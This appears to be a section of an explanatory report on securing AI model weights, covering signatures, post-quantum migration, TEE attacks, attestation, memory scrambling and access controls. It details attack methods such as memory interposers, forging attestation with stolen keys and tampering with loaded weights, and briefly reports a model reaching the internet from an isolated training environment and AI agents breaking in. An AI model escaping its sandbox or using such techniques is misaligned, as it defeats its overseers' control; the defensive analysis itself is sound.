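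A valid signature shows only that the holder of the signing key approved this exact file. If somebody corrupted the model during training, the release system will sign the corrupted version. An intruder could also replace the current model with an older signed checkpoint, which may have weaker safeguards, so the server has to check the version as well as the signature. Signing doesn't prevent copying either, because a stolen model runs just as well without a signature.

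### The discoveries of late 2026

The security of encryption and signatures depends on the mathematics behind them. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many public-key methods, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard.

A large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum effects to solve certain problems much faster, would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one that large, but NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum standards. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the two main ones, ML-KEM for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

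On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement. The main result is a method that would let a quantum computer solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than before, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys of realistic size, it is far slower than existing methods. A group of 21 independent cryptographers reached the same conclusion, according to MeriTalk. Researchers who reviewed the work told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

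Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use, but that it still considered the standards among the strongest available. The finding is therefore a reason to make algorithms easy to replace, but it doesn't let anyone read encrypted weights today.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a more serious warning, advising operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency said in its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

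The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement within the government, but quotes Steve Povolny, a security executive who thinks the two statements concern different questions. One is about what attackers can do now, and the other is about data that they collect now and decrypt later. An attack could also be possible but so expensive that only a few organizations can afford it. AI companies would still be at risk, because states are the attackers most likely to have the money.

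On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used on the internet. Because the problem is mathematical, correcting a programming error won't remove it. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They now intend to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

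The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop such attacks, but a thief with the weights could remove those safeguards and search for the same weaknesses. Models that can find flaws in encryption are therefore among those that most need protection from theft.

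### Which algorithms are affected?

Neither the companies nor the US government have named the affected algorithms. The best public clue is the NSA's technical guidance, which lists certain older methods for operators to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) notes that the list includes 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet connections, while the NSA accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys and a larger elliptic curve as stopgaps. Valsorda concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought.

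Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required the larger curve and 3,072-bit RSA, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) also report in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Valsorda's other evidence is that the NSA now accepts ML-KEM combined with a 256-bit curve, contrary to its previous recommendations. This suggests that the agency is in a hurry, but doesn't show which algorithm worries it. According to Tsai, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed and advises people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The 256-bit curves are the most likely candidate, but the public evidence isn't conclusive.

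The symmetric ciphers that encrypt stored weights are probably unaffected. Every method on the NSA's list is a public-key method. AES-256 is on the agency's separate list of approved quantum-resistant algorithms, as Stern (2026) presented it in March, and iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the December guidance restates that set of algorithms. The recommended remedy also suggests that AES is unaffected, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace only key establishment and signatures and would not fix a flaw in AES. This is a strong inference, but none of the official statements says outright that AES is safe.

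Quantum computers threaten AES-256 much less than they threaten RSA. The best known general quantum attack would cut the search for a key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to be practical.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker who can't read an encrypted message today can store it until a way to break the encryption appears. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, gives the same risk as a reason to replace older cryptography.

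For weights, the danger lies mainly in the network connections. A spy could tap the cable between two data centers and record a whole transfer, including the opening messages in which the machines agreed on a key. If the machines used an elliptic curve and somebody later breaks it, the spy can work out the AES key from those messages and decrypt the rest of the transfer, even though AES itself is still secure. A stolen disk doesn't have this weakness if AES protects both the file and its data key. But the key service sends the readable data key to the inference server over a network, so a spy who has the disk and recorded that exchange could eventually open the file.

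Switching to ML-KEM protects new transfers but not those that someone has already recorded. Some past transfers may be safe because cloud providers had begun to combine ML-KEM with older methods before the warning. But outsiders can't tell which AI companies used this combination on which links.

The harm depends on how long the weights need to stay secret, and Povolny recommends asking this about any data. If a recording takes a decade to decrypt, the weights in it will probably have little commercial value, because rivals will have better models by then, but any patients' records that a private model can reproduce will still be sensitive. The 2026 discoveries make it more plausible that the wait will be short, since Valsorda infers that the new attack runs on ordinary computers.

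By contrast, someone who learns to forge signatures in 2028 can't change a checkpoint that a server checked and loaded in 2026, but can make new files that pass the check on any server that still trusts the old key. According to iTnews, the NSA's guidance therefore calls for new certificates and for re-signing software with the new algorithms. A company that signs its checkpoints has to do the same for them and then remove the old public key from every server that loads a model.

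## Can weights stay secret while a chip is using them?

Once a server has decrypted a weight file to run the model, anyone who can read the chip's memory can copy the weights. Chipmakers partly address this with trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read them. In autumn 2025, university researchers broke into several TEEs with homemade equipment that cost less than $1,000.

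### Why the weights have to be readable

Suppose a chip has to multiply an input of 4 by a weight of 0.5, which should give 2. AES turns the 0.5 into random-looking bits, and multiplying those bits by 4 gives a number that no key can turn back into 2, so the chip has to decrypt the weight first.

A chip could in principle keep the weights encrypted in its memory and decrypt each piece just before using it. But a language model reads a large share of its weights for every token it produces, so the chip would have to decrypt many gigabytes each time without slowing the model down. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, consider this overhead prohibitive for GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI.

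The weights also stay readable for a long time. Jain and colleagues explain that a server copies them into the GPU's memory when the service starts and leaves them there unchanged, perhaps for millions of requests. During training, the weights keep changing and usually sit in a few closely managed clusters. A finished model runs on many machines at once, often in rented data centers, where the AI company controls the software on its servers but the cloud provider owns the hardware and wiring.

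### What a TEE changes

On an ordinary rented server, the cloud provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can read all the memory that the customer's software uses. A TEE blocks that access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data. An AI company that uses a TEE doesn't need to trust the cloud provider as much, but it has to trust the chipmaker.

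When the TEE is in a server's central processor (CPU), the chip encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that no software can read. Intel's SGX protects individual programs this way. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent.

But most of a large model's weights are in GPU memory, which is protected differently. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's recent data center chips encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU and keep the provider's software out of the GPU's memory, but they hold the weights in that memory unencrypted. Someone who probed the memory or got around the chip's built-in software could still read them. Probing is hard because GPU memory is in the same package as the processor rather than in a socket that a thief could tap.

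The protection covers only a connected group of chips that all support it. The largest group Jain and colleagues list is one full rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. A company that spreads a model over several racks has to encrypt the traffic between racks by other means, and a single machine without a TEE breaks the protection for the whole service. The researchers cite measurements in which TEEs increased response times by roughly 10 to 20 percent, and say most companies still run their models without TEEs.

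That fits with the views of the industry leaders and officials whom Gekker and colleagues consulted. They ranked using TEEs for weights, code and data as the fourth most important task in AI security, which suggests they didn't think the work was finished.

### How a server gets the decryption key

A TEE would be of little use if the AI company had to take the operator's word that the server had one. With attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which chip and software are running, and the company checks the statement before releasing the key to the weights.

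The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, shows how this works. It is for model builders whose weights leave their own data centers, for example because a customer insists on running the model on its own servers or in a cloud within its own country. A contract can forbid the customer to copy the weights, but it can't stop the customer from doing so. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

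1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, a server that controls the decryption key, for a challenge. The broker sends back a value that is valid only once.
2. The hardware takes a measurement of the program, normally a hash of its code.
3. The CPU signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurement and a public key belonging to the program, called the transport key. If the builder requires it, the GPU supplies a signed report too.
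4. The broker checks the signature and the chain of certificates that links the signing key to the chipmaker. It also checks whether anyone has revoked those certificates.
5. The broker checks that the report is fresh, meaning that it contains the challenge the broker has just issued.
6. If the measurement matches one that the builder approved, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the transport key and sends it. Only the program inside the TEE can open it. If anything fails to match, the broker sends no key.

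The challenge prevents a dishonest operator from recording a valid report and resending it after changing the software. The transport key prevents the operator from using a valid report from a real TEE to have the broker send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

The builder can also withdraw its approval if conditions change. As with any revoked key, a server that already has the weights in memory can keep using them until it restarts, unless the builder's software requires it to get approval again.

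Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it's safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets users read its memory, the measurement still matches and the broker still sends the key. The builder therefore has to examine the program before approving it and again after every update.

### What 91 passed tests prove

OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard. The tests are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and they feed the software valid and invalid evidence and check its response. A developer whose version passes them all has good reason to think it follows the protocol.

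The tests don't show whether any particular server is secure. Help Net Security points out that they use synthetic certificates instead of a chipmaker's real ones and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program in one ordinary process, without a TEE, and uses a placeholder for the key. A builder needs to separately test the machines it plans to use.

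OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the protocol works on real hardware, though it comes from the company that wrote the standard.

Neither kind of test can rule out a stolen signing key. If an attacker has extracted the key from a chip, the broker can't tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's own. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and cites published research on physical attacks.

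### Reading encrypted memory

Three of those attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Encrypted data passes through the board in both directions.

| Attack | Systems | Access the attacker needs | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
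| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory, which exposes attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Direct access to the hardware | Up to about $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Direct access, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

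The costs come from KU Leuven, the Battering RAM team's university; a 2025 comparison by Keysight, which makes test equipment; and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. States could already afford the expensive version, so the lower price mainly makes the attack affordable for others, such as a technician working alone.

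Battering RAM uses a board that alters memory signals to redirect the processor's requests from one location to another, which gives the attacker access to areas that the TEE should protect. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic and exploit a property of the encryption.

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so if a program writes the same value to the same location twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Suppose a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one location. An eavesdropper sees only two random-looking strings, but once they know what one of them stands for, they can read every later answer by matching ciphertexts, without breaking AES or finding the key.

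A dictionary works well when there are few possible values, as is often the case when a program creates a digital signature. The program may split its private key into short pieces and use each piece to look up an entry in a small table. An eavesdropper who recognizes the encrypted entries can see which one the program fetched and so learn that piece of the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key this way by watching the processor create a single signature.

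Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers avoided this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say Intel switched to the deterministic method to protect up to one terabyte. The newer design also does not protect against replay, in which an attacker makes the processor accept old data as current.

### Why one stolen key matters more than the memory

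Weights are harder to read with a dictionary because they take so many different values. But the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertexts. A thief with an attestation key has a simpler way to get the weights.

Such a thief asks the broker for a challenge and includes it in a report, which makes the report fresh. They copy in the measurement of the approved program, which they don't have to run, and add their own transport key. Then they sign the report with the stolen key, which has genuine certificates from the chipmaker. The report passes all the broker's checks, so the broker sends the thief the key to the weights. The thief also needs the encrypted file, but may find it in a badly guarded backup.

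Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this risk in practice. They took a signing key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date and used it to sign false reports for programs with no protection. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running work, including the software behind a language-model service, outside any TEE.

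If a broker accepts any genuine chip, the thief can buy a server with the same kind of processor and extract its key at home, without entering a data center. A builder can prevent this by accepting only specific chips that it knows to be in guarded buildings, so that the thief has to reach one of those machines. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain projects that use TEEs began to introduce such lists, or checks on a server's location, after learning of the attack.

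The Hacker News (2026) describes DDRop, a September 2026 attack that works on Intel's TDX and server version of SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. It weakens Intel's earlier suggestion that an integrity mode in its newer processors could help against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop uses an interposer costing under $200 that silently drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor goes on reading old encrypted data. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

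The other reason for calm was that all these attacks required physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that doesn't. The researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD chip's attestation keys are derived. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited flaws in the controller that guards its permanent secrets. They demonstrated this on EPYC Milan, an older generation of server chip, which doesn't mean that newer ones have the same flaws. But a builder that still accepts Milan chips can't rely on physical security to protect those chips' keys.

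### Does "out of scope" hold in a rented data center?

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised protection against someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the TEE.fail attack, which affects Intel's newer processors.

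The reply is accurate, since Intel had published this limit in 2021. It also has a practical basis, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. The weakness will therefore remain until customers replace their hardware.

But the exclusion conflicts with a common reason for buying a TEE, which is to avoid trusting the cloud provider. The provider owns the building and employs the technicians, so it has the physical access that the chipmakers exclude. KU Leuven says an interposer could get into a server through data center maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

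How much this matters depends on the attacker. A TEE still helps against a remote hacker who has taken over the provider's management software, or an administrator with broad permissions but no access to the machine room, because neither can physically install a circuit board. A technician acting alone has to open a server, and probably shut it down first. A provider that films its aisles and investigates unexplained shutdowns has a fair chance of catching them.

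None of this helps if the provider wants the weights, or if a government can force it to cooperate. The AI company then relies on the provider's honesty and the laws of the country where the servers are. A large cloud company would lose a lot of business if anyone caught it stealing a customer's model, and that risk may deter it more than the TEE does.

The exclusion is hardest to accept when a customer runs the model on its own premises, because the customer is then the most likely thief and has unlimited time alone with the hardware. OPAQUE designed its standard partly for this situation. The builder can still make copying more difficult and easier to prove in court, but it can't assume that the chip will keep the weights from a determined customer.

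The same problem arises with small models inside products such as cameras. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an image-recognition model in a TEE on the device, where an attacker who controls the main operating system can't read it. The researchers report that it made unmodified models 6 percent slower to respond. Their threat model excludes invasive physical attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, although anyone who buys such a device can open it.

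Intel advises customers to find out how well the operator physically protects the platform, and says operators can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines hold. A customer who uses a TEE therefore still has to trust the operator, though less than they would without one.

### Changing a model while it runs

Memory access also lets an intruder alter a model. In October 2026, the hardware-security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on an Nvidia computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The researchers changed the weights remotely in less than a minute. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the model told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to the hospital.

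For the attack to work, the intruder generally has to be on a network that reaches one of two auxiliary computers in the server, either the data processing unit (a chip that helps run the data center) or the baseboard management controller (which lets administrators manage the server remotely). The operator must also have switched off certain security settings. These conditions rule out a casual attacker, but they aren't far-fetched, since another researcher had disclosed several flaws in management controllers that summer.

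Signed checkpoints don't prevent this kind of tampering, because the intruder changes the weights after the server has checked the signature. To detect it, the operator would have to keep checking the weights in memory or regularly test the model's answers to known questions.

Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure them. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one called the attacks fundamentally the same as earlier ones that read and write memory directly. Both sides may be right, because the technique is old and has known defences but still works where operators have left them off.

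The demonstration was mainly about tampering, but an intruder who controls the data processing unit can also read memory. They might therefore copy the weights, though extracting a terabyte would take far longer than changing a few values. A properly configured TEE should block both reading and writing, because it treats such auxiliary devices as untrusted.

### Scrambling the layout of memory

An AI company that can't use a TEE, or doesn't want to rely on one alone, can make stolen memory harder to interpret. Ordinary AI software stores a model's weights in long, unbroken stretches of GPU memory, in a predictable order, because this is efficient. Thieves who copy the memory can use that order to work out where each layer begins and ends.

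CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues built, loads the layers in a random order and scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte pages. The model's own software uses a map to find them, so the calculations don't change. The system also fills the link between CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against an attack that copies GPU memory and then tries different arrangements of the pieces until the model gives a known correct answer. They reconstructed 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time, because 64 megabytes fill 32 memory pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

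But the number of possible orders matters only if the thief has to guess the whole order at once. Each page contains readable weights, so a thief who found a way to judge whether one page follows another would need to compare at most 992 ordered pairs. The experiments didn't rule out such a method, and Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually find a way around their defence. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret.

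The test of the second attack, eavesdropping on the link between CPU and GPU, is weaker evidence. The researchers simulated the eavesdropping device and tried to copy a small image classifier with two possible answers. Shuffling reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. This shows that shuffling defeats one known method on a model far smaller than a language model.

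CloakLM had no measurable effect on the models' response times when it reshuffled their pages about once every thousand steps or less often. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds to that of a model with 30 billion. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes out of memory from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. That delay doesn't make the weights safe, but it gives a monitoring system more time to react. The tests didn't include any model close to a trillion parameters.

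CloakLM's main weakness is that it depends on the server's operating system, drivers and hypervisor (the provider's software that runs the virtual machines) being trustworthy. An attacker who controls any of these can read the map and put the pages back in order. A TEE is designed to resist that attacker, while CloakLM is designed to resist people who tap the hardware or reach the memory from a neighbouring machine. The two defences therefore complement each other, though neither is complete even against the attacks it is designed to resist.

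### A sealed module for the weights

Engineers could instead seal the weights and the chips that use them in one tamper-resistant box, which receives questions and returns answers but has no function for releasing the weights. Hardware security modules already protect small keys this way. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing such a module for AI weights eighth in importance.

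The idea removes several of the weaknesses above, because an interposer has to sit between processor and memory, and an outsider couldn't reach any gap between them inside the box. But while a device that guards a few dozen bytes can be small and slow, one that guards a terabyte has to contain many powerful processors, carry away their heat and exchange data quickly with other boxes. Technicians also couldn't open it to replace a faulty part without destroying or moving the weights. The module is still a research goal, and although a ranking by experts shows that they want one, it doesn't show that anybody can build one at a reasonable price.

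### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem by letting a chip calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. The simplest form of RSA allows this for multiplication. It encrypts a number *m* by raising it to a fixed power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Since 3ᵉ × 5ᵉ = 15ᵉ, a computer that multiplies the encrypted 3 by the encrypted 5 gets the encrypted 15 without decrypting any of the three numbers.

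RSA can't add encrypted numbers in this way, and a model needs both addition and multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption supports both. Its ciphertexts contain small random errors that grow with each operation, so the computer has to refresh the ciphertexts regularly to keep the errors from corrupting the answer. The ciphertexts are also much larger than the numbers they hide, and steps other than addition and multiplication need approximations.

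All this commonly makes general calculations thousands to hundreds of thousands of times slower, depending on the method, the task and the hardware. If the slowdown were 10,000 times, an answer that now takes five seconds would take about 14 hours. Special chips could make the method much faster, but it could still be too expensive for a service with millions of users.

Most research on homomorphic encryption also has a different purpose, which is to hide a user's data from the company that runs the model. That company keeps its weights readable. To hide the weights from a cloud provider, the AI company would have to encrypt them with its own key and decrypt every answer on a machine it trusts. The leading schemes depend on lattice problems, as the new post-quantum standards do, so the safety of the encrypted weights would depend on mathematics that Anthropic's November papers have made slightly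 less certain.

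## How do access controls limit the people and programs that can copy weights?

Computing on encrypted weights is still too slow for a large model, so the weights have to be readable on some machines. Some people and programs need to use those machines, and access controls limit which ones can and what they can do there. Encryption doesn't replace these controls, because a thief who takes over an account that is allowed to read the weights gets them decrypted.

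### An engineer with a copy of the file

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether last night's checkpoint writes better code than last week's. Her account has permanent permission to read the storage where the company keeps its checkpoints. She copies the one-terabyte file to a machine with enough chips to run it, gives the model 1,000 programming problems and counts how many it solves.

A developer who downloads model weights to run an evaluation needs only a score, but her download creates another copy of the company's model on a machine she chose. She may forget to delete it, or she could put it on a drive and take it home. A hacker who steals her credential can download the weights without her knowledge, and so can a malicious program hidden in a software package she installs for the test. An AI coding agent working under her account can also copy them.

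If 500 people work this way, 500 accounts can copy the model, and the company probably doesn't know how many copies exist.

### Narrowing access

The simplest improvement is to keep fewer copies of the weights. This stops a thief who looks for a copy the company has forgotten, such as an old backup or a file on a stolen laptop. Thiergart said in May 2025 that AI researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back. When weights are kept only on approved machines, researchers have to share those machines and sometimes wait for them. A company that sells access to a model can't cut the number of copies very far, because it needs them wherever it serves users.

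Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. If an engineer needs to read two checkpoints, her account shouldn't be able to open the others or change any of them. A thief with her credential could still steal those two. People also can't always predict which files they will need, so they either request new permissions often or request far more than they need at the start. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one way to discourage overly broad requests. When employees searched for a resource in the company's internal permission system, GPT-4 suggested a specific role that would give them access to it.

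Permissions can also expire. Suppose 200 engineers each need the weights on two of the 20 working days in a month. If their permissions are permanent, a thief can use any of the 200 accounts to copy the weights on any day. If each permission lasts only for the days its owner needs it, only about 20 accounts have access on a typical day (200 × 2/20). Expiry, like revoking a key, doesn't affect copies already taken. It can also stop a long training run halfway through, so the programs that manage such runs need longer permissions than people do.

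Two-party authorization stops an engineer who acts alone or a thief who controls only one account. Anthropic described its version in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security measures, the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. A remote hacker who has the employee's password still lacks the physical key. The second person can check the stated reason, and a false reason is evidence against whoever wrote it.

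This control interrupts two people instead of one, and nobody may be available to approve an urgent request at night. The approver also has to know that the request is genuine. According to the newsletter thezvi, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, in autumn 2026 through flaws in other companies' software. An intruder who can read such chats may learn who approves requests and which reasons sound plausible.

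A program that loads weights many times a day can't wait for a person to approve each load, so it usually has standing permission. Anyone who can change that program can make it copy the weights, so the company also has to control changes to its code. OpenAI said in 2024 that changes to its infrastructure code needed approval from several people. Anthropic said it required extra reviews for some changes and used Claude to help review routine ones, especially in less sensitive files, to avoid slowing its engineers down. That seems reasonable for minor changes, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a good reason to insist on a human reviewer for the code that guards the weights.

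### Restricting software and networks

Most computers run any program their user starts. With allowlisting, a computer runs only programs on an approved list, which stops a thief from installing a tool that searches for weights and uploads them. Anthropic uses allowlisting on employees' devices and claims only that, together with its detection software, it blocks "less sophisticated malware". That modest claim is appropriate because approved programs can do harm too. If the list includes Python, the programming language most AI researchers use, a malicious Python script can still run. Requiring approval for every script would be impractical because researchers write new ones all day. A strict list is much easier to maintain on servers that run the same few programs for weeks.

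An isolated network makes it hard for outsiders to reach the weights and for anyone inside to send them out. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations, and that it reached its weight storage over private links to reduce exposure to the internet. Researchers in such a network can't download public datasets or new software themselves, so the company has to check these and bring them in.

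OpenAI went further in autumn 2026, after one of its models reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to have no access to it. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes training the company's most capable models offline, with stored web pages in place of the live internet. OpenAI's aim was to keep its models in, but the isolation also makes it harder for a thief to take weights out.

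Even a short list of approved connections can leave programs with some access to the internet. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI kept a few connections for collecting measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own testing then found weaknesses in almost all of these services, each allowing limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since fixed flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

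Outsiders can't easily tell how isolated the network is now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considered complete isolation infeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needed outside connections. Both descriptions could be accurate if the cluster has no general internet access but keeps a few controlled links, in which case the weights' isolation depends on the least secure link.

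### The same evaluation without the file

With a hardened interface, which runs the model but never hands over its file, the engineer's evaluation would go like this:

1. She signs in and sends a request that names the checkpoint and the set of problems.
2. The evaluation service checks that she may test this checkpoint. The service has permission to read the weights, but she doesn't.
3. The service loads the checkpoint onto isolated servers that run only approved software.
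4. The model answers the problems, and another program scores the answers.
5. The service sends her the answers and the score, and records the request.

She learns the same things as before. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the 1,000 answers total about four megabytes of text, while the weight file is 250,000 times as large. A thief with her account can run the model, which may be harmful in itself, but can't download the file. There are no weights on her machine for the malicious package to copy. Because her access is now less dangerous, the company may also let her run routine tests without a second person's approval, which saves her time.

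An interface to a model protects the weights only if it limits what users can ask for. Suppose a user wants to test a new way for the model to choose its next word, and the service lets her upload a program that runs on the machine that holds the weights. That program could read the weights and send them back in pieces, disguised as answers. The service can avoid this by running her program on a separate machine that receives only the model's outputs.

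Researchers who study a model's inner workings need access to its internal values, which can reveal its weights. In a simple layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get *y* = *Wx*. If the interface let a researcher choose any *x* and see the exact *y*, then setting *x* to (1, 0, 0, …) would return the first column of *W*, and (0, 1, 0, …) would return the second. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 requests would reveal every weight in the layer. The service could accept only ordinary text as input or limit how many internal values it returns, but either rule would make some experiments impossible.

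So the company has to keep adding functions to the interface or let some researchers bypass it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research exceptions were sometimes vital, with other controls to compensate. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks. Neither document gives the number of exceptions, which would reveal more about who can copy the weights than the general rule does.

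The engineers who maintain the evaluation service can still reach the weights, either directly or by changing the service, but there might be ten of them instead of 500. A company can ask those ten to get second approvals, use only approved software and work under close supervision, which would be too burdensome for its whole research staff.

Logging supports these controls by recording which account used which weights, and when. It helps the company notice unusual access and find out afterwards what a thief took, but it doesn't block the theft. It may also deter an insider who expects to get caught. Logging inconveniences researchers little, but the company has to pay people to investigate the alerts. It also has to keep the logs where the administrators whose activity they record can't edit them.

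### How far the companies' own accounts go

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own defences in these documents, and outsiders mostly cannot verify the descriptions. Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 new controls, that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early designs. It did not claim "total assurance" against the threats it had considered.

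Anthropic counts anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, as a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill. Its ASL-3 commitment covered only insiders without such access, although its two-party rule does make theft harder for the sophisticated group. In its May 2025 announcement, the company said it would keep improving its defences against these insiders.

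In 2024 OpenAI said that it followed least privilege and that permissions for sensitive resources expired. Two years later, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. Both statements can be true, because the later changes may have concerned resources that the expiry rule didn't cover. But the first was so general that someone who read only that one would probably have assumed there was less left to fix. The company also said in August 2026 that it was "further controlling access to model weights".

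### When people with permission pass weights on

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a link to download the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta had chosen who would receive the weights, but it gave every recipient complete, usable files, so a single careless or dishonest recipient could leak them.

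Meta could have kept the files and let researchers run the models on its servers. That would have prevented this kind of leak but ruled out much of what researchers wanted to do. Within weeks of the release, for example, a Stanford group had trained the smallest LLaMA model further to follow instructions. To allow such training on its servers, Meta would have had to build a service that let outsiders do it safely, at a time when it was trying to make the models widely available for research.

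In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help trace a copy to whoever received it. The watermark may make other customers more careful, but it didn't help Mistral get the model back.

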